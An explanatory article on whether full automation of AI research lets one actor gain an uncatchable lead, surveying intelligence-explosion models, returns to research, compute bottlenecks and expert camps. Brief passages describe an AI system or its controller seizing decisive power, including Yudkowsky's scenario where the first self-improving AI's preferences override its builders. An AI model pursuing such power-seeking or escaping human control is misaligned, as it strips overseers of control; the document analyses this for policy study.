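# Does the first actor to fully automate AI research gain a lead that rivals cannot close?

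## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making better AI systems, including ideas, code, data, experiments and training runs. Some researchers, company leaders and strategists hold that the first actor to hand all of this work to AI systems, while no one else can, gains a self-reinforcing lead that rivals cannot close. The actor might be a company, a state, or a small group in control of either. The strongest form of the claim adds that the leader could then dominate everyone else. Supporters have used the claim to argue for export controls on chips and tighter security at AI companies.

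### AI research and its automation

Much of the daily work in AI R&D is repetitive. *When AI starts writing itself*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, lists adjusting hyperparameters (the settings that govern how a model trains), running thousands of tests, comparing outputs and looking for ways to get more performance from the same hardware. AI systems already do some of this. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the report from an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts any use of AI that speeds up AI R&D as automation.

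The claim requires both full automation and sole possession. Full automation is reached when AI systems do all the work of AI R&D at least as well as the best human staff, with no step waiting for a human. Sole possession means that one actor has full automation and no rival has it or can use it.

A developer can improve its AI by adding compute, the hardware that trains and runs AI systems and tests new ideas, or through software progress, which means getting more from the same hardware with better algorithms, data and methods. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the difference with invented numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Spending more moves the developer up this curve. A better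 algorithm shifts the whole curve, so doubling efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% result to $5 million. Amodei writes that leading companies often find efficiency gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times, and that they put the savings into training smarter models.

Software matters most to the claim because it can improve faster than hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a developer can use an improved AI system for research almost at once, whereas new hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper focuses on a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which automated research compresses years of AI progress into months or less without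 more hardware.

A lead can also be measured in two ways, which people often confuse. The time lag is how long after the leader a rival reaches the same level. Amodei used this measure in January 2025 when he judged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to the performance of US models seven to ten months older. The capability gap is how much better the leader's AI is than the rival's on the same day.

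If AI progress speeds up, a rival that stays the same number of months behind needs a much larger multiple of the leader's compute to catch up. Suppose AI becomes four times as efficient each year, which was roughly Amodei's guess at the time, and a rival trails by six months. The rival then needs 4^0.5 = 2 times the leader's compute to get the same result. If progress runs ten times as fast for both of them, six months covers five years of progress at the old pace. A rival still six months behind then needs 4^5 = 1,024 times the leader's compute, about five hundred times the earlier multiple.

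### The four premises

Writers on the subject put the argument in different ways, but it needs all of the following:

1. Full automation makes AI progress much faster.
2. The speed-up widens the leader's capability gap.
3. Rivals cannot obtain the same capability in time, either through their own research or through diffusion, the spread of a capability by publication, products, imitation, staff moves or theft.
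4. The leader can turn the gap into power over others.

The first premise rests on a feedback loop in which automated researchers build better AI, which makes the automated workforce larger and faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems do expert-level research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The loop could still die out, because new ideas get harder to find and experiments use up compute.

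Faster progress doesn't by itself widen a gap. If two savings accounts earn the same interest rate, the ratio between their balances stays the same, however high the rate is. Katja Grace (2014) raised a version of this problem in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading-group discussion. She asked why intelligence should explode when invested money also makes more money, yet people expect it to grow steadily.

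The usual answer is that better AI speeds up further AI progress. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe believers as reasoning that if the pace of progress depends only on how good the best available AI is at research, whoever has the better AI also improves faster, so any gap can only grow. That follows if each actor has only its own AI to work with, but not if rivals can rent, copy or steal the leader's, so the second premise depends heavily on the third.

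The fourth premise concerns matters outside AI research, since a country that falls behind in AI may still have nuclear weapons and a larger industrial base. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper on policy research questions, says a national project would likely automate AI development first, and then the development of other technologies that bring military superiority. That second stage takes time and may require factories and field tests. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) objects that a small lead is usually not enough for decisive power, and that protecting the leader's advances from theft does not stop competitors from developing their own strengths. It makes an exception for a breakthrough on only one side.

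Someone can therefore accept the first three premises and deny the fourth. They can also worry about one actor becoming dominant without accepting the first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that AI systems that can replace ordinary workers could give their developer a large economic advantage, and perhaps stable control, even if AI research is not automated.

### Why this is more than a large market share

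Companies have held big leads in AI before and lost them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the claim's best-known supporters, gives an example in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, it looked far ahead of Google, but a year and a half later Google was competing seriously. Google could catch up because OpenAI's success did nothing to slow Google's own research. A firm with most of a market still faces competitors who can hire its staff, copy its products or undercut its prices.

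Under the first three premises those remedies come too late, because the leader's product also does its research. By the time a competitor has copied one generation, the leader is several generations further on. Governments could still tax such a company, regulate it or break it up. If the fourth premise also holds, even that protection fails. In their account of what believers expect, Amadori and colleagues note that an actor with enough of an advantage could forcibly stop all other AI programmes, by threat or by attack.

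### Where the idea came from

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the first premise. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. "Later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines," he wrote, and he believed that human survival depended on building the first ultraintelligent machine early. His argument compared machines with people, and he gave no reason in it why one developer should pull away from another.

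The philosopher Nick Bostrom took that step in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Even today's strongest military power does not have such an advantage, and an actor could do catastrophic damage without one.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's book, reduces his case to a chain of propositions: a system that undergoes an intelligence explosion is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a system with that advantage determines the fate of the world. The paper objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way. Without such a measure, it is hard to say how large a lead would be enough for a decisive advantage.

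The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting in Grace's reading group, agreed with Bostrom that an actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage if AI capabilities changed very quickly, especially if the change surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. When another member brought up a team with a billion-dollar budget whose productivity rises 10,000-fold, Christiano replied that the team would still have only a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

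Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that a decisive lead does not require a sudden jump. His 2019 post for the research group AI Impacts, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, addressed the common objection that one project would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. He conceded that the Industrial Revolution counts against his view, because it concentrated power in a few leading nations, but there were always at least a few of them, and they kept each other in check.

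By 2023 the idea had reached investors. In a fundraising presentation that TechCrunch reported on that April, Anthropic predicted that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Amadori and colleagues reproduce the passage. The prediction refers to "companies" in the plural, so it doesn't claim that a single company would hold the lead. Anthropic also wrote the presentation to persuade investors that the next round of spending would settle the contest.

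Aschenbrenner published the most forceful version of the argument in 2024. He wrote that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which case a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. People often quote the line without that condition. Elsewhere in the chapter he writes of leads of one to three years, and compares their effect to the technological edge the US-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

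Aschenbrenner is much less sure of the third premise. He thought security at American AI companies was so weak that China could steal the automated researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. If China were then less cautious than the United States, it might even reach superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) first. So he thinks the United States could lose its lead if it doesn't protect it.

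Amodei's remark of January 2025 is more guarded still. He wrote that if China could not obtain millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful AI, at least for a while. It was unclear whether this would last, he wrote, but because AI can help to make smarter AI, there was "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Amadori and colleagues quote only the end of that sentence, which makes the claim sound firmer than it was.

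The leader in Amodei's scenario is also a group of countries, and he expected several American companies to have the necessary chips, so no single company would hold the lead alone. Export controls keep rivals out by leaving them short of hardware. The remark supports a weaker claim than the one about the first actor to automate research, although both depend on the same feedback loop.

### Three camps

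Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three "doctrines". The dominance doctrine is that the first actor to develop sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. The extinction doctrine is that humanity will probably lose control of superintelligent AI and die out or permanently lose its power. The replacement doctrine is that AI will take over much human work, with large benefits and serious social harms, while states and markets carry on in recognisable form. Amadori and colleagues work at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture, and their paper ends with a call for urgent international coordination.

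The paper does not grade the camps on the four premises, but its descriptions and quotations allow a rough table.

| Camp | 1. Much faster progress | 2. Wider gap | 3. Rivals too late | 4. Power over others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the leader protects its lead | Yes, for the people in charge of the AI |
| Extinction | Mostly yes | Some members agree | Some members agree | Yes, but the AI itself holds the power |
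| Replacement | Mostly no | No common view | No common view | No |

The first two camps both tend to expect automated research to speed progress up dramatically, but they disagree about whether anyone could control the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk and a clear member of the extinction camp, believes in a kind of first-mover advantage. He has written that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could end up mostly determining the outcome for intelligent life from Earth. In that scenario, the AI has the advantage, and the company or country that built it loses along with everyone else.

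Members of the replacement camp usually dispute the first premise, that AI research will be fully automated. Yann LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, said that human-level AI was years or decades away. The critic Gary Marcus and the researcher François Chollet doubted that existing methods would ever reach it. These objections leave open what would follow if full automation arrived. Amadori and colleagues also place essays by Amodei and by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in this camp. Both men expect very fast progress, but the essays describe a world that AI makes richer without overturning its political order.

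That puts Amodei in two camps, and he has also put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. The paper acknowledges that many experts fit more than one of its categories. One of its citations for the uncatchable lead is also weaker than it looks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, calls such a lead plausible at some point, but the cited article argues that the race between the United States and China was largely a fiction, promoted in part by people who stood to gain from it.

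Specialists also disagree about the first premise. Those at CSET's July 2025 workshop could not agree whether growing automation would make AI progress accelerate or level off. They warned that new data might not settle the question, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

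## Would automated research make AI progress accelerate?

Full automation could cause a one-time jump in the speed of AI progress when a huge automated workforce takes over from a few thousand people. Progress could also keep accelerating after that, because each improvement in AI enlarges the workforce that makes the next one. The first premise of the argument for an uncatchable lead requires only much faster progress, so a large enough initial jump might satisfy it. Most published modelling deals with continued acceleration, which is harder to establish.

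### The loop and its workforce

Suppose a developer has an AI system that can do expert research. The developer runs many copies of it on its own chips to look for better algorithms, training methods and data. Some of their discoveries reduce the computing power needed to run AI, so the same chips can run more copies. Others reduce the computing power needed to train AI, so the developer can train a more capable system on the same chips, and each copy then does better research. Either way, the developer starts the next round with more research labour, without buying chips or hiring staff.

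Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of automated researchers on how much text OpenAI's compute could generate. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues treat this as one researcher's working day, so OpenAI's compute could do the daily work of 10^13 ÷ 500,000 = 20 million researchers. They allow for a roughly tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

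The assumption about running costs may not hold at first. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson raise this possibility in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They point out that early systems might need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect efficiency gains to lower running costs soon afterwards.

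Progress would speed up by less than the research workforce grows, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to share the compute for experiments. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden suppose that 30 equally capable AI systems replace each human researcher and that each system thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour grows 900-fold. Drawing on small surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model, they guess that software progress would become between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. These figures are deliberately cautious, as several of their methods pointed to more than 8.

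### Why r = 1 is the dividing value

Progress will keep speeding up after the jump only if the research workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson give the example of an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Suppose two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, while the workforce only doubles.

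Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on. Infinitely many such doublings would fit into eight months. Something would stop the process before then, but progress would keep getting faster until it did.

Chan and colleagues express the same race in an equation that economists use to study innovation:

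dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, some of their effort is wasted. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

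Before automation, E depends on how many people a company can hire. After full automation, it depends on A. If software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour, then E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation, and writing c for k^λ, gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β)

The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. If r equals 1, the exponent is zero and the growth rate stays constant. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls.

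The equation E = kA holds exactly if every improvement makes AI cheaper to run. It is less certain for improvements that make AI smarter, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one smarter researcher is worth.

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements have recently taken to double the efficiency of training. The next ones take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, the total time is

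4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

This calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the initial jump. But a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, as if they never got in each other's way. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 instead. With that value and the same r, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and a tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead of 17 months. λ therefore has a large effect on how soon the acceleration would become noticeable, although r determines whether it happens at all.

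Eth and Davidson also work out a case where r = 0.7 and automation has already cut the first doubling to one month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Those five doublings improve software about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If the pattern continued, the seventh doubling would take about six months, which is their estimate of the pace before automation. So progress can be unusually fast for a year or more even if r is below 1, as long as the initial speedup is large.

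### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past data by calculating how many times software quality doubled each time total research effort doubled. Ho and Whitfill (2025) did this for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. They used the number of published papers in each field as a stand-in for research effort, and measured software quality using existing estimates of how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen.

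The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% intervals are wide: 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields. The intervals for those two fields include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge weaknesses in their data. Papers on language models leave out relevant work in neighbouring fields, such as the computer vision research that inspired a technique used in the transformer, the design behind most language models. They had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. They also say that their estimates of λ are unrealistically high, but hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than λ or β alone.

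Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research input by OpenAI's staff and compute instead of by the number of papers. Between 2022 and 2025, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency across the industry roughly tripled each year. If compute accounts for two thirds of research input, as they guess from spending, these figures imply an r of about 0.96. This is so close to 1 that a small error in any of the figures could change whether progress is predicted to accelerate. The estimate also leaves out research done elsewhere, which OpenAI's staff can use too.

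### Two forecasts

Eth and Davidson, and later Davidson and Houlden, based forecasts on such estimates. Both pairs held the amount of hardware fixed after full automation, although it would probably keep growing.

| | Eth and Davidson (March 2025) | Davidson and Houlden (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| r with fixed hardware | About 0.5 to 2 | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 |
| Pace just after full automation | Software doubles every month or two, instead of every six months | 2 to 32 times faster, median 8 |
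| Later pace | Doublings every few days or faster, if progress accelerates | About a 60% chance of more than 3 years' progress within one year, and about 20% for more than 10 years' |
| Room for improvement | Unknown, perhaps very large | A factor of 10^6 to 10^16 |

In the later forecast, a "year of progress" means a year of AI progress at the recent rate, from software and added compute combined. Davidson and Houlden assume that each has contributed half, so achieving three years of progress in one year through software alone would take six years' worth of software progress. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2, a 2019 language model that struggled to stay coherent, from the first version of ChatGPT.

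The later forecast is much less extreme at its upper end. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year is out of reach unless researchers find a radically different approach to AI. This is partly because they account for researchers getting in each other's way, which Eth and Davidson left out of their worked examples. In one of those examples, with r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the doubling time shrinks from a month to under five days after four more doublings. With r = 2.5, Davidson and Houlden find that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles once. They also assume that r falls steadily as the software approaches its limits.

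Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 depends heavily on judgement, and they write that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". They start with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision. They double it to 2.8, because better training produces smarter researchers as well as cheaper ones, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. Then they cut it to 3 because the compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever-larger hardware on which new algorithms might work. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 to account for easy discoveries that people will have made by 2030. The result is close to the initial estimate only because the adjustments nearly cancel out.

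### Growing compute and smarter researchers

In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, two economists review several reasons an acceleration might not last. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are most uncertain about how much a more capable AI system speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Historical data are little help here because people did nearly all of the research.

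The data also come from years when AI companies were adding compute very quickly. Chan and colleagues warn that some of what looks like software progress may depend on that growth. The transformer brought large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs, so it would have looked like a modest improvement if compute had not grown. If many discoveries are like this, r would be lower once compute stopped growing. A shortage of compute for experiments, discussed in the next section, could lower it further.

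Other omissions may instead lead to underestimates of acceleration. Most estimates of r leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools and further training on particular tasks. Most of the models also account only for extra researchers, although a more intelligent researcher may make discoveries that no number of mediocre ones could. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) therefore calls them models of a "labour explosion" and regards them as something of a lower bound on what might happen.

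Ho and Whitfill are less sure that gains in intelligence would make progress accelerate. They agree that endless copies of GPT-2 would achieve little, and that the returns to intelligence in research could be very high. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so measuring progress by intelligence might give a lower r.

### Limits on parallel work

The standard equation also implies that, with enough researchers, progress at any moment can be arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. Two teams that write the same paper have produced only one useful paper. Engineers cannot double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there are, because they have to identify, build and test improvements in sequence.

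Many of the calculations in an AI training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a developer run more experiments at once but do not shorten each experiment by much. A million automated researchers would also need time to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds "parallelisation technology" to the model, meaning tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at once, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as research labour grows, the standard result still holds. If it improves more slowly than labour grows, but faster than technology in general, progress accelerates later and less sharply. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise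 indefinitely.

So if r is below 1, progress will not keep accelerating in Trammell's model either. But an r above 1 is not enough to show that it will, because the outcome also depends on how quickly parallelisation technology improves, which hardly anyone has tried to measure. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

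Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. Copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share their results instantly, so switching from people to machines could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. The copies may also develop better judgement about which experiments to run. At present they think too much alike, and he suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

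### The time each round takes

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas developers improve AI in rounds. In each round, they come up with an idea, test it, train a new system and use that system to work on the next idea. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of the improvement in determining whether growth goes to infinity.

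He takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The systems now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This works only because the time per doubling shrinks towards zero. If every doubling takes at least a week, at most about 200 fit into four years, and the speed stays finite.

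Growth can still be very fast under that restriction. If each round adds the square of the current level, a level of 2 grows to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then more than three million after four rounds of fixed length. In a continuous model with the same rule, the level would reach infinity in a finite time.

Ord's result does not refute these models, since few people who use them expect anything to become infinite, but it does weaken the link between r and later growth. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after could be the start of an unlimited explosion or of a process that never becomes one. Measurements over a short period cannot show which, because the outcome depends on how r and the generation time change. Ord regards an r above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

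The most obvious obstacle to shorter rounds is long training runs, which can currently take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that a developer can use some of its efficiency gains to save time. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, the developer can cut a run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left to make the system more capable. It can also keep improving an existing system without training a new one from scratch.

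In a rough research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson (2025) estimated how much retraining would slow such an explosion. If the first training run lasts 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months under all but very extreme assumptions. If the first run lasts 30 days, it takes about twice as long, and usually more than seven months. Even a few extra months could matter to rivals in a race. Davidson and Houlden later found that adding retraining to their model hardly changed the results, but they had already allowed for training time in their estimate of the initial speed.

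### Scarce data

AI systems also need training data. Chan and colleagues report that, after 2028, internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around the shortage by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that pass an automatic check.

AI research suits this method because an agent can change a training program and quickly see whether it runs better. In biology, checking a result may take a slow and expensive experiment. Automated research could therefore make AI much better at AI research while its abilities in other fields lag, which would make the leader's advantage narrower than the growth of A suggests.

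Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that software progress means getting the same abilities from less compute and less data, so acceleration does not require ever more data, though it does require better data. Human experts can provide good examples only up to their own level, and beyond that AI would have to produce its own. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. Ho and Whitfill think an explosion would be less likely if most past software progress came from better data, although AI systems might also learn to improve the data themselves. They propose controlled experiments to measure how much of that progress came from better data.

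### The ceiling

No fixed set of chips can support unlimited intelligence, so r must eventually fall below 1. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far AI is from this limit by comparing it with people. They guess that training the first fully automated researcher will take about 10^28 calculations, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. Allowing for error, they estimate that AI training could become 100 to a million times more efficient before it matched human learning. They think efficiency could then improve by another factor of 10^4 to 10^10, because AI can study far more material than a person has time for and can use methods of learning that brains cannot.

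The total is a factor of 10^6 to 10^16, or about 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden call this a massive remaining uncertainty. They note that Epoch AI has documented a hundredfold gain in training efficiency over three years, but no much larger gain over any period. If r starts at their median estimate of 1.2, progress speeds up at first and begins to slow after software has improved by a few orders of magnitude.

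Ord expects a lower limit on the generation time to take effect before the ceiling does. He finds it plausible that progress will speed up while automation shortens each round, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he said that self-improving AI would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, though he still found one credible. He does not consider progress without an explosion safe, because if automation made progress ten times faster and the pace then stopped rising, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human rate.

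## Could a shortage of compute prevent a runaway lead?

Making AI research ten times faster would take compute as well as a large automated workforce, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers cannot tell good ideas from bad ones without chips, and that chips do nothing useful until someone has an idea to try. If the stock of hardware stays fixed after full automation, millions of AI researchers could end up waiting to run experiments.

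Small experiments do not always show whether an idea will work in larger models. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good in small training runs and then failed in large ones, according to an essay on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter. Other ideas, such as training models to reason at length, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2.

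Experiments also compete with other uses for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between compute for running experiments, for running existing AI systems, and for training new ones, and a shortage of any of the three could slow progress. After full automation the researchers are AI systems, so running them leaves fewer chips for experiments.

### A formula with two inputs

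Economists often describe production that needs both labour and equipment with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies it to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is the compute for experiments, L is research labour and Y is the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today. The weight α (alpha), between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters relative to labour.

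The exponent ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is above 0, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a lack of compute. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, like bakers and ovens. A bakery with two ovens gains a little from a third baker and almost nothing from a hundredth. If ρ is exactly 0, the formula becomes K^α · L^(1−α), and each doubling of labour raises the pace by the same percentage, so the pace has no upper limit.

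Suppose the weights are equal, so α = 0.5, and ρ = −0.2. Compute stays at 1 while labour grows. Because the exponent on L is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and the labour term disappears. What remains is

Y = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 2^5 = 32

Unlimited labour would therefore make software progress only 32 times faster. The speed-up approaches that limit slowly. It is about 10 times with a thousand times as much labour, and about 24 times with a million times as much.

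| ρ | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | None |

The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. It is also proportional to compute, so an actor with twice the chips has a ceiling twice as high.

A developer could not stay at its ceiling forever on the same chips, because new ideas get harder to find and each one takes more experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) conclude that if ρ is below 0, software progress on fixed hardware can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. If ρ is 0, acceleration is possible only if r (the returns to research effort) exceeds 1. When r measures the returns to labour and compute together, it must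 exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when the two are weighted equally. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r were all below 2.

### Evidence from four AI companies

For a long time the only estimates of ρ came from other industries. Forethought's note gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15. A 2014 estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to ρ = −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Epoch AI researchers used that estimate to argue against a software-driven explosion.

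Whitfill and Wu instead assembled 27 yearly observations of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024, covering staff, wages, research compute and the price of renting chips. They then examined how the companies had responded to prices. When chips get cheaper relative to staff, a company will buy much more compute per employee if it can replace people with compute, but not if it needs the two in fixed proportions.

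The result is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 2, companies use four times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. Their baseline estimate measures research compute in raw calculations and gives 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 when they allow for their doubts about the data. On this estimate, labour replaces compute easily and there is no ceiling. Their "frontier experiments" estimate instead counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. It gives −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, which rises to 0.42 with the same allowance. The formula does not permit a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable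 from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

The same spending data can suggest that research labor can substitute for compute or that it cannot, depending on how compute is priced. Over the period, the companies put a growing share of their research money into compute. The baseline version uses the price of a single calculation, which was falling steeply relative to wages, so the companies appear to have been switching to the cheaper input, as buyers do with substitutes. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, the companies were spending more on an input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

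Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. A news report said that OpenAI's research compute cost a third as much as its training compute in 2024, and they applied that fraction to every company in every year. The number of large experiments therefore never changes in their data, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, and with equal weights it implies a ceiling of roughly 300.

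Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They think the available data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they must. Some forecasters assume a severe shortage. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, partly for simplicity. In that model, automating every researcher would not speed up algorithmic progress unless the developer also got more chips.

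### Why the limit may be weak

Davidson thinks that figures from other industries exaggerate the problem. His main reason is that AI can improve by several routes, and only one of them has to avoid the shortage. In the formula, a ρ below 0 means that the scarcest input holds back everything else. But a developer might learn enough from small experiments, build better tools around its existing models or have the models produce better training data, and it would choose whichever route the chip shortage slowed least.

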